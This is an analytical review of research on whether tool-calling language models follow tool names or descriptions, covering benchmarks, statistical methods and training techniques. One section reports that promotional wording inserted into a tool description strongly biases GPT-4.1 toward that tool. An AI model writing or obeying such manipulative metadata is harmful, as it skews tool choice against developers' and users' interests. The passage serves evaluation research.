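The accuracy before each change comes from a separate run of the same unaltered test, and it varies by one point between runs. The drops in accuracy after changing descriptions or parameters are about as small as this variation, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that either change reduced accuracy.

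Every original task in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' study had only one candidate tool. When they changed only the descriptions or the parameters, the model could still omit the call or fill it in wrongly, but it had no other tool to choose, so the test could not show whether the new text would lead it to a wrong one. Only the conditions with a distractor offered a choice. This weakens their conclusion that developers should watch the growth of a tool list more closely than minor revisions of descriptions and parameters.

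A fairer comparison would start with several similar tools and then revise their descriptions. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that Qwen3.5-9B can usually fill in renamed parameters correctly when it has only one tool to consider, even though the examples still used the old names.

The failures with the distractor may not come from choosing the wrong tool either. Of the 22 tasks that went from right to wrong in the main run with all the changes, 20 had an invalid or incomplete call and two had a wrong value. SchemaShield-Lite, a repair method that keeps any tool the model has already named, fixed 19 of the 22, so the model can't have named the distractor in those 19 calls. The distractor seems to have made Qwen3.5-9B more likely to leave a call unfinished or omit the tool's name, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the drop to worse tool selection.

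They also tried stronger changes on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, half of them from categories with more than one function. Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 tasks that it had solved before, and again every failed call was invalid or incomplete. GPT-4o-mini fell only 2.5 points under the same conditions, from 86.5% to 84.0%. These tests combined all the changes, including three distractors, so they don't isolate the effect of the revised descriptions or parameters.

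### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

AgentRobustBench changes descriptions without adding a tool. Zhou and colleagues had a language model reword either the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions in all 199 tasks. One description changed from "Retrieve a list of collectable items in a specific game" to "Obtain a list of collectible items available in a certain game". For comparison, they also reworded the user's request or added typos to it. The table shows the effect on the same 21 models.

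| Text changed | Average drop (points) | Largest drop for any model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions, reworded | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Parameter descriptions, reworded | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| User's request, reworded | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| User's request, with typos | 7.7 | 13.1 |

Reworded tool descriptions lowered accuracy for ten models, raised it for eight and left it unchanged for three, which is about what chance alone would produce. Even the largest drops were within the margin of error, which is about nine points for any one model's drop.

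The result is reassuring for a developer who wants to polish a description, but it is much weaker evidence that models read descriptions. In the gene-mutation task, for example, the only other tool is for collectible items, so the name `mutation_type.find` is enough to identify the right tool. In ToolRobustBench, where some tools are very similar, vaguer descriptions did lower success.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident. Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, rate samples of the reworded descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the meaning. Tool descriptions averaged 4.98 and parameter descriptions 4.72. In one of the worst cases, the description of the parameter `sigma` in a random-number tool changed from "Standard deviation" to "Variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if a user asks for a standard deviation of 3, a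 model that takes the new description literally might wrongly enter 9, while a model that relies on the name will enter 3, because sigma is the usual symbol for standard deviation.

### When several tools would do

Rewording can have a much larger effect when more than one tool fits the request. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool, with the same parameters and names that differed only in a final 1 or 2. They edited one description and tested both orders, because GPT-4.1 strongly favored whichever copy came first. When the description was rewritten in a professional tone, GPT-4.1 made 1.11 times as many correct calls to the edited copy as to the original. A longer description raised the ratio to 1.32. Adding a sentence that called the function the most effective one and urged its use "whenever possible" raised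 it to 7.5. GPT-4.1 still made a correct call in 78.9% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical, so measuring only accuracy would have missed almost the entire shift.

A sentence in a tool's description can affect the choice much more when the tools' scores are close. Suppose the odds of choosing one tool over another are e^*d*, where *d* is the difference between their scores. If two tools fit equally well, *d* is 0, and a sentence that adds 2 to one score changes the odds from even to about 7 to 1. If the right tool's score is 6 higher, adding 2 to the wrong tool's score still leaves odds of about 55 to 1 for the right one. Harmless rewording can therefore shift many choices between equivalent tools without causing many errors on a benchmark where only one tool is right.

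### Whether the model calls a tool at all

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, studied how wording affects whether a model uses a tool or answers without one. One set of 504 multiple-choice questions asks about properties of molecules, such as the number of rings, and the tools return the exact answer. In most of the tests, the model requested a tool by writing a plain-text line that begins with CALL. The researchers wrote three descriptions of the same tools and combined each with five wordings of the question.

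| Model | Questions with a call, first description (%) | Second description (%) | Third description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 97 | 88 |
| Phi-4 | 50 | 94 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89 | 100 | 98 |

For Phi-4, the choice of description nearly doubled how often it used a tool. The effect on accuracy follows from a simple identity. If *c* is the share of questions on which a model calls a tool, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are its accuracy with and without a call, then

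accuracy = *a*₀ + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Phi-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly with the first description. Models were right at least 97% of the time when they called a tool, so Phi-4 must have been right only about 52% of the time when it didn't. If those two rates stayed the same, the second description would raise its accuracy to about 95%.

The wording of the question also affects how often a model calls a tool. On a similar set of questions about graphs, Llama-3.1-8B was tested with five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. It called a tool nearly every time under one wording and less than a third of the time under another. The main cause was an instruction to respond with only the letter of the answer, which the model seems to have treated as a reason not to call a tool. When every wording ended with the same neutral sentence, the gap between the highest and lowest call rates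 shrank from 69 percentage points to 9.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested the models' built-in format for tool calls, which is closer to how developers normally use the models. With this format, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called a tool on practically every molecule question, whatever the wording. The problem remained on mathematics questions, where the tools only help with steps of the solution. Qwen3-8B called a tool on 24% to 84% of these questions, depending on the wording.

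## What a fall in accuracy shows

Accuracy may fall after researchers alter a schema because the model relied on the text they changed. But the change may also have made the task impossible, or the scorer may have rejected a correct call. A small sample can produce a drop by chance, and a new distractor can produce one without any renaming. Researchers can also miss a model's reliance on names, because accuracy may barely change when names are removed, even if the model follows the name whenever it conflicts with the description.

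### Is the altered task still solvable?

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows noise to make a task harder but requires that the task remain solvable. Otherwise an agent could fail because the task had become impossible. The benchmark adds noise to users' requests and tools' outputs, not to tool names, but the same rule makes sense for altered schemas.

Their method makes the rule essential. A language model generates the noise, and the researchers search for the prompt θ that makes this noise do the most damage to a strong reference agent:

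maximize *L*(θ) subject to *S*(θ) = 1.

Here *L* is the reference agent's loss in performance, and *S* is 1 if the task is still solvable and 0 if not. Without the constraint, the search would favor impossible tasks, because no agent can complete them. The researchers then used the same prompt for all 24 models they tested, and accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. This figure seems to be relative to the clean score, because they report a drop of 24.1% on VitaBench, one of the benchmarks they altered, although scores fell by only about nine points.

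Their printed examples show that the rule can be hard to apply. A user asks how many suitcases a flight reservation includes, and the tool's clean output lists one bag. An incomplete output omits the cabin class but keeps the number of bags, so the agent can still answer. An erroneous output lists three bags, and the agent has little reason to doubt it. The agent can discover the mistake only if a second call or another tool returns the correct number. Otherwise, "three" is a reasonable answer that the benchmark would count as a failure.

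Accuracy can fall because the text left in a schema no longer identifies the right tool. Suppose a perturbation makes the right tool indistinguishable from one other tool on a share *u* of the tasks. Even a perfect reader has to guess on those tasks, so its accuracy is 1 − *u*/2. If *u* is 20%, accuracy falls by ten points without any reliance on names. Masking `sort_data_ascending` in SEL-BIRD may have had this effect.

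Zheng and colleagues checked whether cases were still solvable under one of their perturbations, which removes information from a tool's output. An annotator reviewed 60 cases and judged whether the answer could still be recovered, at least in part. The researchers also counted the cases that at least one of their seven models solved.

| Severity | Recoverable by a person | Solved by at least one model |
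|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

They conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That is convincing for the light level, but at the heavy level the annotator could recover nothing in 13 of 20 cases, so many of those failures are weak evidence about the models. The table also shows that one model's success is enough to prove a task solvable, but a task that all seven models fail may still be solvable. A tester who alters schemas could run the same check by giving people the altered text and asking which tool they would call.

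### Correct calls that the scorer rejects

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested nine models on 200 single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, then retested them with one change at a time. In one condition, Llama 3.1 70B reworded the user's request. One of the researchers checked 50 of the reworded requests and found no change in meaning. In the other condition, the researchers kept the original request but added related tools, which raised the average number of candidate tools from 2.7 to 5.6. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the drop in percentage points in parentheses.

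| Model | Original | Reworded request | Larger toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 (14.0) | 92.5 (4.0) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 (16.0) | 90.5 (4.0) |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 (13.0) | 95.0 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 (12.5) | 96.5 (1.0) |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 (17.5) | 87.0 (7.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 (7.0) | 89.0 (2.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 (16.0) | 87.0 (5.5) |
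| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 (13.5) | 88.5 (2.0) |
| Average | 94.3 | 80.6 (13.7) | 90.8 (3.5) |

The table omits Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose accuracies in the paper are identical to GPT-4o mini's and do not match the drops listed beside them. The paper gives every drop as a percentage of the original score, so it lists GPT-4o mini's 16-point fall as 17%.

Rewording the request seems to lower accuracy about four times as much as doubling the toolkit, but Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor blame the scoring for most of the failures. They traced 70–90% of the errors on reworded requests to mismatched argument values. For example, one request asks about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the answer key accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The reworded request has "Miami,FL", so models entered "Miami, FL" and were marked wrong, even though that is the right city.

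If the same share applies to the errors that rewording added, other kinds of mistake account for only one to four of the 13.7 points. Some of the mismatched values may be real mistakes, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the fall the scorer caused.

Strict matching creates a false drop only if it rejects more correct calls after the change than before. Renaming a tool doesn't change the user's request, so most wrongful rejections should occur in both conditions and cancel out. Strict matching is right for tool names, but it is riskier when a parameter description is reworded. If the new text gives "Paris, FR" as an example, a model may switch from "Miami" to "Miami, FL" and be marked wrong because the answer key lacks that form.

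Some benchmarks score argument values more flexibly. *CONFETTI* (2025) uses a separate model to measure how well a text value agrees with the reference. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) requires the exact tool name but uses GPT-5.2 to judge whether the arguments are equivalent to those in the reference call. The judge may accept an alias or another format, but not a date range in place of a single date. *RGFC* (2026) still includes a strict measure, which checks whether a value appears in the wording of the request. The paper acknowledges that this can penalize valid paraphrases.

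Flexible scoring can produce the opposite error by accepting a wrong value that resembles the right one, such as Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. A tester can sometimes run both calls and compare the results.

### How much could be chance?

GPT-4 chose the right tool in 84 of RoTBench's 105 clean cases, or 80%. Another sample of 105 similar requests would probably have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent tasks:

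SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/105) ≈ 0.039.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That is about 8 points here, so the interval runs from 72% to 88%.

The formula slightly understates the error in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 tasks and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. At a perfect score, the formula gives an error of zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. GPT-5.4 mini got all 48 clean requests right in the interface tests of ToolRobustBench, which gives a Wilson interval of about 93% to 100%.

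A drop in accuracy is less certain than either score, because both scores vary. If two conditions used separate sets of 105 tasks and accuracy was near 80%, a drop of up to about 11 points could be due to chance.

Using the same tasks in both conditions makes the comparison more sensitive. Some tasks are hard for a model whatever the tools are called, and comparing each task with its altered version removes that variation. Miller derives this for two models that answer the same questions, but it also applies to one model under two conditions. If the scores in the two conditions have equal variance and correlation ρ across tasks, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ.

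Suppose a model solves 84 of 105 tasks with the original names and 74 with altered ones. (These numbers are invented.) Twelve tasks went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, for a drop of 9.5 points. If the researcher treats the scores as separate samples, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the drop could be chance. The paired calculation uses the number of losses, *b*, and the number of gains, *c*:

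SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(14 − 100/105) / 105 ≈ 0.034.

The margin is now about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A reader can't do this calculation from two published averages, because they don't include *b* and *c*. If task outcomes change at the same rate as in this example, a test needs about 400 paired tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. With separate tasks in each condition, it would need about 1,100 per condition.

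More cases do not always provide more independent evidence. RoTBench's Slight environment, for example, uses each of its 105 requests twice. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test that asks several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for related cases by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

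A model's answers also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026) points out that one model's score can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each task reduces this noise, but it can't make up for having few tasks. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is evenly spread, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

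### A new tool along with the new name

When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor enlarged the toolkits, accuracy fell by 1 to 7.5 points, although every original tool kept its name. An experiment that renames a tool and adds a similar one could therefore show a drop of this size even if the new name had no effect. To separate the effect of the name from that of the added tool, the experiment needs a condition that adds the similar tool but keeps the original name. AgentRobustBench used a neutral suffix for a similar purpose, and most of the drop remained with that suffix.

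Distractors cause models to make other errors besides choosing the wrong function. Depending on the model, choosing the wrong function accounted for 23% to 56% of the failures caused by the larger toolkits. In other cases, the model chose the right function but gave it wrong arguments, or made two calls instead of one.

An added tool may also be a valid choice. In one example, a user asks for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League. The more appropriate call requests that team's position, but with the larger toolkit, a model called `football_league.ranking`, which returns the whole league table. The table would include the answer, so the user might well be satisfied. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor removed new tools whose definitions were too similar to the original, but such a filter can miss a different tool that also answers the question.

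### Why removing names can cost almost nothing

A drop in accuracy can mislead even when it is measured correctly. In an invented example, a test has 100 requests, each with five tools to choose from. The names identify the right tool for all but 10 requests, and the descriptions identify it for all but 5. No request is in both groups. When neither the name nor the description is usable, the model guesses and is right one time in five.

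| Right answers out of 100 | Description present | Description absent |
|---|---|---|
| Name present | 100 | 92 |
| Name absent | 96 | 20 |

With names alone, the model gets 90 of 100 requests right and correctly guesses 2 of the other 10. With descriptions alone, it gets 95 right and correctly guesses 1 of the other 5. With both, it has at least one clear cue for every request.

Removing the names lowers accuracy by 4 points, and removing the descriptions lowers it by 8. A model that follows the description first and uses the name as a backup would produce these results, but so would a model that follows the name whenever it is clear and reads the description only when it isn't. The larger drop without descriptions therefore doesn't show that the model relies mainly on them.

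Swapping the tools' names reveals the difference between the two models, as it did with the two versions of Laya. The model that prioritizes names follows a misplaced name on 90 requests and gets 10 right, while the model that prioritizes descriptions gets 95 right.

Removing the names lowers accuracy so little because the model can use the descriptions instead. If the two cues contributed separately, removing both would lower accuracy by 4 + 8 = 12 points, but it falls by 80. The other 68 points come from requests for which the model can choose the right tool from either cue alone.

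The two-by-two table is still necessary for interpreting the swap. The model scored 96 without names, so the descriptions are good enough to identify the right tool, and vague descriptions can't explain a score of 10 after the swap. If the model had scored only 40 without names, a low score after the swap would be much weaker evidence that it follows names over descriptions. The bottom right cell shows how much the rest of the schema helps. A score of 60 there, instead of 20, would mean that the model could get many of the answers from the parameters or the order of the tools.

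### The conditions for a decisive experiment

A decisive experiment must test all four cells of that table and include a conflict test, using the same requests and the same tools in the same order throughout.

| Names | Descriptions | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Accuracy in the clean condition |
| Meaningless | Original | Whether the descriptions are sufficient |
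| Original | None | Whether the names are sufficient |
| Meaningless | None | Whether parameters or list order reveal the tool |
| Swapped | Original | Which cue the model follows in a conflict |

The researcher should run the clean condition twice, since any difference between the two runs must be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model.

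Each perturbation should change every tool name in the candidate set. This avoids guessing by elimination and unequal amounts of perturbation, which both complicated RoTBench's results. The parameters should stay the same in all five conditions and should not be enough on their own to identify the tool.

The scorer should record the choice of tool separately from the arguments. In the conflict test, it should also record whether the chosen tool matches the request by description, by name or by neither. Meaningless names should be easy to copy, such as `tool_07`. If a model still writes an unlisted name, the researcher should count that answer separately, because it may be a copying error like those that RoTBench's typos caused.

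## Training models to rely on descriptions

In ordinary training data, a tool's name and description agree, so a model doesn't learn to prefer the description. Researchers have therefore changed the names during training while keeping the correct answer consistent with the description.

Four methods train models to rely on descriptions. Ye and colleagues developed RoTTuning along with RoTBench. Lin and colleagues used function masking to train Hammer. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, ToolRL-DR, on the kinds of altered tasks in AgentRobustBench. Khan and colleagues trained Laya with randomized names.

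| Method | What changes in the training examples | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| RoTTuning | Some examples have misspelled, random, reversed or shuffled names | Copying strange names exactly, and following descriptions when names are shuffled |
| Function masking | Random strings replace the names of tools and parameters | Choosing by description when names carry no information |
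| ToolRL-DR | Examples contain duplicates, near copies with misleading suffixes, abbreviated names or reworded text | Telling similar tools apart |
| Name randomization | Names become neutral strings or move onto other descriptions | Choosing by description, sometimes against the name |

### RoTTuning: noisy copies of correct calls

Ye and colleagues started from the 105 requests in RoTBench and had GPT-4 write new ones in the same style. They discarded any that overlapped too much with the examples given to GPT-4, which left 4,077. GPT-4 then solved these requests with the original tool names, using up to nine turns for each. Each turn became a separate training example, for a total of 12,247.

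The researchers then added copies with altered names and parameters: 3,000 each in the style of the Slight, Medium and Heavy environments, and 1,500 in the style of Union. This brought the total to 22,747 examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a general-purpose model from 2023, on these examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

The table gives tool selection scores in percent. The middle column is the same model trained without the noisy copies.

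| Environment | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-7B, clean examples only | LLaMA-2-7B, RoTTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.00 | 74.29 | 76.19 |
| Slight (typos) | 77.14 | 65.24 | 72.38 |
| Medium (random or reversed) | 84.29 | 61.90 | 70.48 |
| Heavy (shuffled) | 60.00 | 50.48 | 65.24 |
| Union (mixed) | 58.10 | 40.00 | 63.81 |

Ye and colleagues emphasize that the RoTTuning model's scores vary by only 12.38 points across environments, compared with 21.90 for GPT-4. The 21.90 figure is the difference between GPT-4's scores in Clean and Union. GPT-4 scored highest in Medium, so its full range is 26.19 points, and the gap between the two models is larger than they report.

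But a model can also have a narrow range because it never scores very high, rather than because it is robust. The RoTTuning model's best score is 8 points below GPT-4's best, and its worst is 6 points above GPT-4's worst, so more than half of the difference in range comes from the lower maximum.

The comparison with clean training is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-4, because both trained versions were trained on requests modeled on the test and GPT-4 was not. Adding the noisy copies raised tool selection scores by 2 points in Clean, 15 in Heavy and 24 in Union. It also nearly doubled the amount of training data, although the copies contained no new requests.

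The training probably also taught the model to copy names accurately. Across all five environments, it called nonexistent tools only 3 times, compared with 23 for GPT-4 and more than 50 for each ToolLLaMA model.

The noisy copies may have slightly reduced accuracy when names were good. In Clean, the share of cases with the right tool and parameters fell from 60.95% to 55.24%, and the share of completely correct calls fell from 45.71% to 42.86%. These are net losses of six and three requests, so chance could explain both.

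### Which kind of noise helped

Ye and colleagues also trained versions with only one kind of noise. The last column shows estimated accuracy on the Heavy cases with shuffled tool names, calculated as for GPT-4.

| Noise in training | Slight (%) | Medium (%) | Heavy (%) | Estimate for shuffled tool names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 27 |
| Typos | 71.9 | 68.6 | 51.9 | 33 |
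| Random or reversed names | 62.4 | 65.7 | 49.5 | 27 |
| Shuffled names | 69.0 | 71.0 | 60.5 | 46 |
| All kinds | 72.4 | 70.5 | 65.2 | 54 |

Training with shuffled names helped in every noisy environment, while training with random and reversed names did not help with shuffled ones. Even on random and reversed names, training with shuffled names produced the higher score, by 11 cases out of 210.

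Ye and colleagues take these results as evidence that training in one noisy environment helps in the others. This holds for typos and shuffled names, but much less for random and reversed ones. The amount of noise may also have affected the results. If the training examples followed the benchmark's design, Medium-style examples renamed only half the tools, while Heavy-style ones shuffled every name.

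### Hammer: a random string for every name

Lin and colleagues replaced all the names in a masked example, so a model can't choose by elimination. They started with a public set of 60,000 function-calling examples that Salesforce had used for its xLAM models. For each example to be masked, they made four changes:

1. They replaced the name of every candidate function with a random string.
2. They did the same for the names of the parameters.
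3. They gave each default value a new random value and added it to the parameter's description.
4. They changed the reference call to match the new names.

Suppose a user asks, "Will it rain in Oslo over the next three days?" This made-up example shows the result for one tool:

```text
Before
  get_weather: "Returns the weather forecast for a city."
    city: "Name of the city"
    days: "Number of days to forecast"   (default: 1)
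  Reference call: get_weather(city="Oslo", days=3)

After
  xq7_vkd: "Returns the weather forecast for a city."
    b4t: "Name of the city"
    wz_9: "Number of days to forecast. Default: 5"
  Reference call: xq7_vkd(b4t="Oslo", wz_9=3)
```

The last change is essential because if the reference call still contained `get_weather`, training would reward the model for writing a name that the schema does not list. Like the new names, the new default value makes the model read the description instead of relying on its memory of forecasts that default to one day.

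Lin and colleagues varied the share of masked examples while training Qwen2-1.5B on Seal-Tools, a benchmark they had also used to test masked names. After one pass through the training data, they tested the model on Seal-Tools and API-Bank. More masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank.

Their explanation is that a model trained without masking overfits to the names in its training data. Those names help on a test from the same source but not on one with different naming conventions. Because training made only one pass over the data, the experiment doesn't show whether heavy masking lowers the final score on Seal-Tools or only slows learning.

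### Separating masking from the other change in Hammer

The released Hammer models also differ from xLAM because Lin and colleagues changed 7,500 of the original examples. They had noticed that training a model to choose functions made it worse at recognizing when no function was suitable, so they removed the right function from the list in each of these examples and changed the correct answer to an empty list.

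These examples teach a model when not to make a call and do not require changing the names. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues varied the share of these examples in a training set of 10,000. A larger share made the model better at recognizing unsuitable functions but less accurate when it did need to make a call. Overall results were best at about 10%, close to the 11% they used for Hammer.

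The comparisons between finished models combine both changes. The most useful comparison applies Hammer's training to DeepSeek-Coder, the base model for xLAM-7B-fc. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for choosing functions.

| Benchmark | xLAM-7B-fc | DeepSeek-Coder-7B with Hammer's training |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 90.1 | 83.5 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| ToolAlpaca | 67.3 | 83.8 |
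| Seal-Tools | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Nexus Raven | 54.1 | 93.8 |
| Average | 72.6 | 85.4 |

The average rose by almost 13 points, with the largest gain on Nexus Raven, but both API-Bank scores fell. The smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, and their API-Bank scores fell by 9 and 14 points.

The losses are surprising because more masking had helped on API-Bank in the experiment that varied only the amount of masking. The names in the original training data may resemble API-Bank's more than those in Seal-Tools do, in which case masking would discard a useful resemblance. The added examples could also have caused the losses if they made the models too reluctant to call a function. Lin and colleagues did not train these models with only one of the two changes, so they could not determine which was responsible.

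### ToolRL-DR: rewards for solving altered tasks

RoTTuning and Hammer use supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce a reference call. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and an existing training method, ToolRL. An answer earns up to 1 point for its format and up to 3 for the right tool and arguments.

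For each task, the model writes four answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*₄. The method compares each reward with the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*).

Training makes answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

Zhou and colleagues kept this method and changed only the data. They replaced ToolRL's 4,000 clean tasks with 3,984 altered ones, divided evenly among the 16 kinds of perturbation in AgentRobustBench that don't involve runtime errors. Robotics researchers call this approach domain randomization. They vary a simulator's conditions so widely that the real world is more likely to resemble something in training.

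Misleading metadata lowered accuracy by an average of 45.0 points for the original ToolRL model and 33.1 points for ToolRL-DR. Accuracy on the clean tasks was about the same, at 63.8% and 64.3%, though each figure has a margin of error of 6.5 points. A version trained on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered tasks had a drop of 36.4 points from misleading metadata.

| Change to the metadata | ToolRL (%) | ToolRL-DR (%) |
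|---|---|---|
| Misleading suffix, cost | 19.6 | 46.1 |
| Misleading suffix, response time | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Neutral suffix, cost | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Neutral suffix, response time | 31.4 | 46.1 |
| Abbreviated name, cost | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| Abbreviated name, response time | 6.2 | 13.9 |

A misleading suffix lowered the original model's accuracy by about 16 points compared with a neutral one. After the new training, the difference was only 3 points. Accuracy also rose above the 32% expected from a random choice between the tool and its copy.

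However, the model may not have learned to read descriptions. If the training tasks have the same design as the suffix tests, the model could have earned its reward by avoiding names that end in `_Budget`, `_Fast` or `_1`. This rule would also work on the test tasks, even though they are different from the training tasks.

Accuracy with abbreviated names remained very low. The answer key for these tests is doubtful, and the training method may also contribute. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved only 4% to 5% of these tests before training, so all four answers would usually miss the abbreviated tool and earn similar rewards.

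Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to explain the improvement. A supervised version of the same 3-billion-parameter model, trained on the clean ToolRL data, dropped 44.3 points, almost the same as the original ToolRL model. The altered data made the difference, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether supervised training on it would work as well.

### Leaving misleading metadata out of the training

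Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on other kinds of perturbation helps a model handle misleading metadata. They trained two versions of the model on equally large sets of altered tasks. One set contained only reworded or misspelled text and additional tools, while the other also included misleading metadata.

| Training | Accuracy with misleading metadata (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean tasks (ToolRL) | 18.8 |
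| Reworded text and additional tools | 23.0 |
| The same, with misleading metadata | 30.3 |

When training included no misleading metadata, accuracy rose by 4.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), a little over a third of the gain when it did. The smaller gain is better evidence of a general skill, because the model could not have learned from this training to avoid particular suffixes.

The reported drop makes the transfer look slightly better than it was. The drop shrank by 6.2 points, from 45.0 to 38.8, but about 2 of those points come from lower accuracy on the clean tasks.

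The general skill ToolRL-DR learned may be persistence rather than reading descriptions. It also did better after runtime errors, which its training never included, partly because it gave up less often. Failures in which it made no further call fell from 380 to about 240. A more persistent model could gain a few points on many kinds of altered task.

### Neutral names and contradictory names

Khan and colleagues made the clearest comparison between removing the information in a name and making it wrong. They trained one version of Laya with extra examples that replaced the option names with neutral strings, and another with extra examples that paired the names with other descriptions. The table compares both with ordinary training on the same 951 questions.

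| Extra training examples | Original names: right option (%) | Letters as names: right option (%) | Names moved: right description (%) | Names moved: followed the name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 85.3 | 33.1 | 58.8 |
| Neutral strings | 85.7 | 86.8 | 41.0 | 51.6 |
| Names on other descriptions | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 6.8 |

After training with neutral strings, the model followed the name in 51.6% of conflicts between name and description. Ordinary training with different random seeds gives rates in the same range, so the neutral strings may have had no effect. Training with names placed on other descriptions cut the rate to 6.8%.

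Names moved through the list in a fixed order in both training and the main test. When Khan and colleagues rearranged them at random instead, the version with the low rate still followed the name only 1.0% of the time, so it had not simply learned to undo one particular swap.

A small model of the choice shows why the two kinds of example have such different effects. Suppose there are two options. A matching name adds α to an option's score, and a matching description adds β. The right option's lead over the wrong one is then

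- α + β with the original names,
- β with neutral names,
- β − α with the names exchanged.

Training changes α and β to increase the probability of the right choice, which is 1/(1 + e^−*L*) for a lead of *L*. With the original names, training increases both α and β. With neutral names, it increases β but doesn't change α, because the name doesn't affect the score. Training increases β and reduces α only when the names are exchanged.

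With α = 5 and β = 3, the model is right almost every time with the original names and 95% of the time with neutral names, but only 12% of the time with exchanged names. At 95%, it has little left to learn from neutral names. Laya was in much the same position after ordinary training, since it scored almost as well with letters as with the original names.

Masking can still be useful for a model that has not learned to use descriptions (a low β). Lin and colleagues found that xLAM-1B-fc did much worse when they masked the names, so it had more to learn from masked examples than Laya did. But they did not test whether Hammer follows the description when a name contradicts it.

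Experiments on Laya's internal connections suggest that both parts of the score changed. When Khan and colleagues cut off the descriptions in every layer, the version with ordinary training followed the name on 88.1% of a sample of conflicts, compared with 68.8% for a version trained with both neutral strings and moved names. Names therefore seem to have lost some of their influence, as well as being outweighed by the descriptions.

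### Questions with unfamiliar options

Models learn to favor descriptions more easily on familiar sets of options than in general. Khan and colleagues trained another pair of models without the hardware and sentiment questions. One had ordinary training, and the other also had examples with neutral strings and moved names.

| Questions | Ordinary training: followed the name (%) | Altered names in training: followed the name (%) |
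|---|---|---|
| Departments and topics, included in training | 53.7 | 9.2 |
| Hardware and sentiment, not included | 68.2 | 27.3 |

The remaining rate was three times as high on the unfamiliar questions as on the familiar ones, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the training transfers only partly. But the reduction was almost as large on the unfamiliar questions, at 41 points compared with 44. Ordinary training also left a higher rate on the unfamiliar questions, perhaps because names such as "positive" and "negative" are hard to ignore.

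Tool-calling models face a harder version of this problem because a developer can give them hundreds of tools they have never seen, while Laya had to handle only two new sets of three and five options. Training with moved names would be easy to try on these models, since it only requires swapping the names in a schema and updating the reference call.

### What a preference for descriptions may cost

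Training with altered names did not make Laya less accurate with the original names, but Laya scored slightly lower after this training when Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions. Without descriptions, four runs of ordinary training scored between 82.2% and 84.1%, and three runs that included neutral strings and moved names scored between 80.7% and 83.0%.

Relying on descriptions could do much more harm when a description is wrong. Companies sometimes change what a tool does without updating its description, and providers can write descriptions to attract more calls. A model that gives descriptions more weight might be even easier to influence with promotional sentences than GPT-4.1 was in the test by Faghih and colleagues.

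Khan and colleagues' conflict test also gives an idea of this drawback. If its answer key had treated the names as right and the descriptions as misplaced, Laya would have scored 58.8% after ordinary training and 6.8% after training with moved names.

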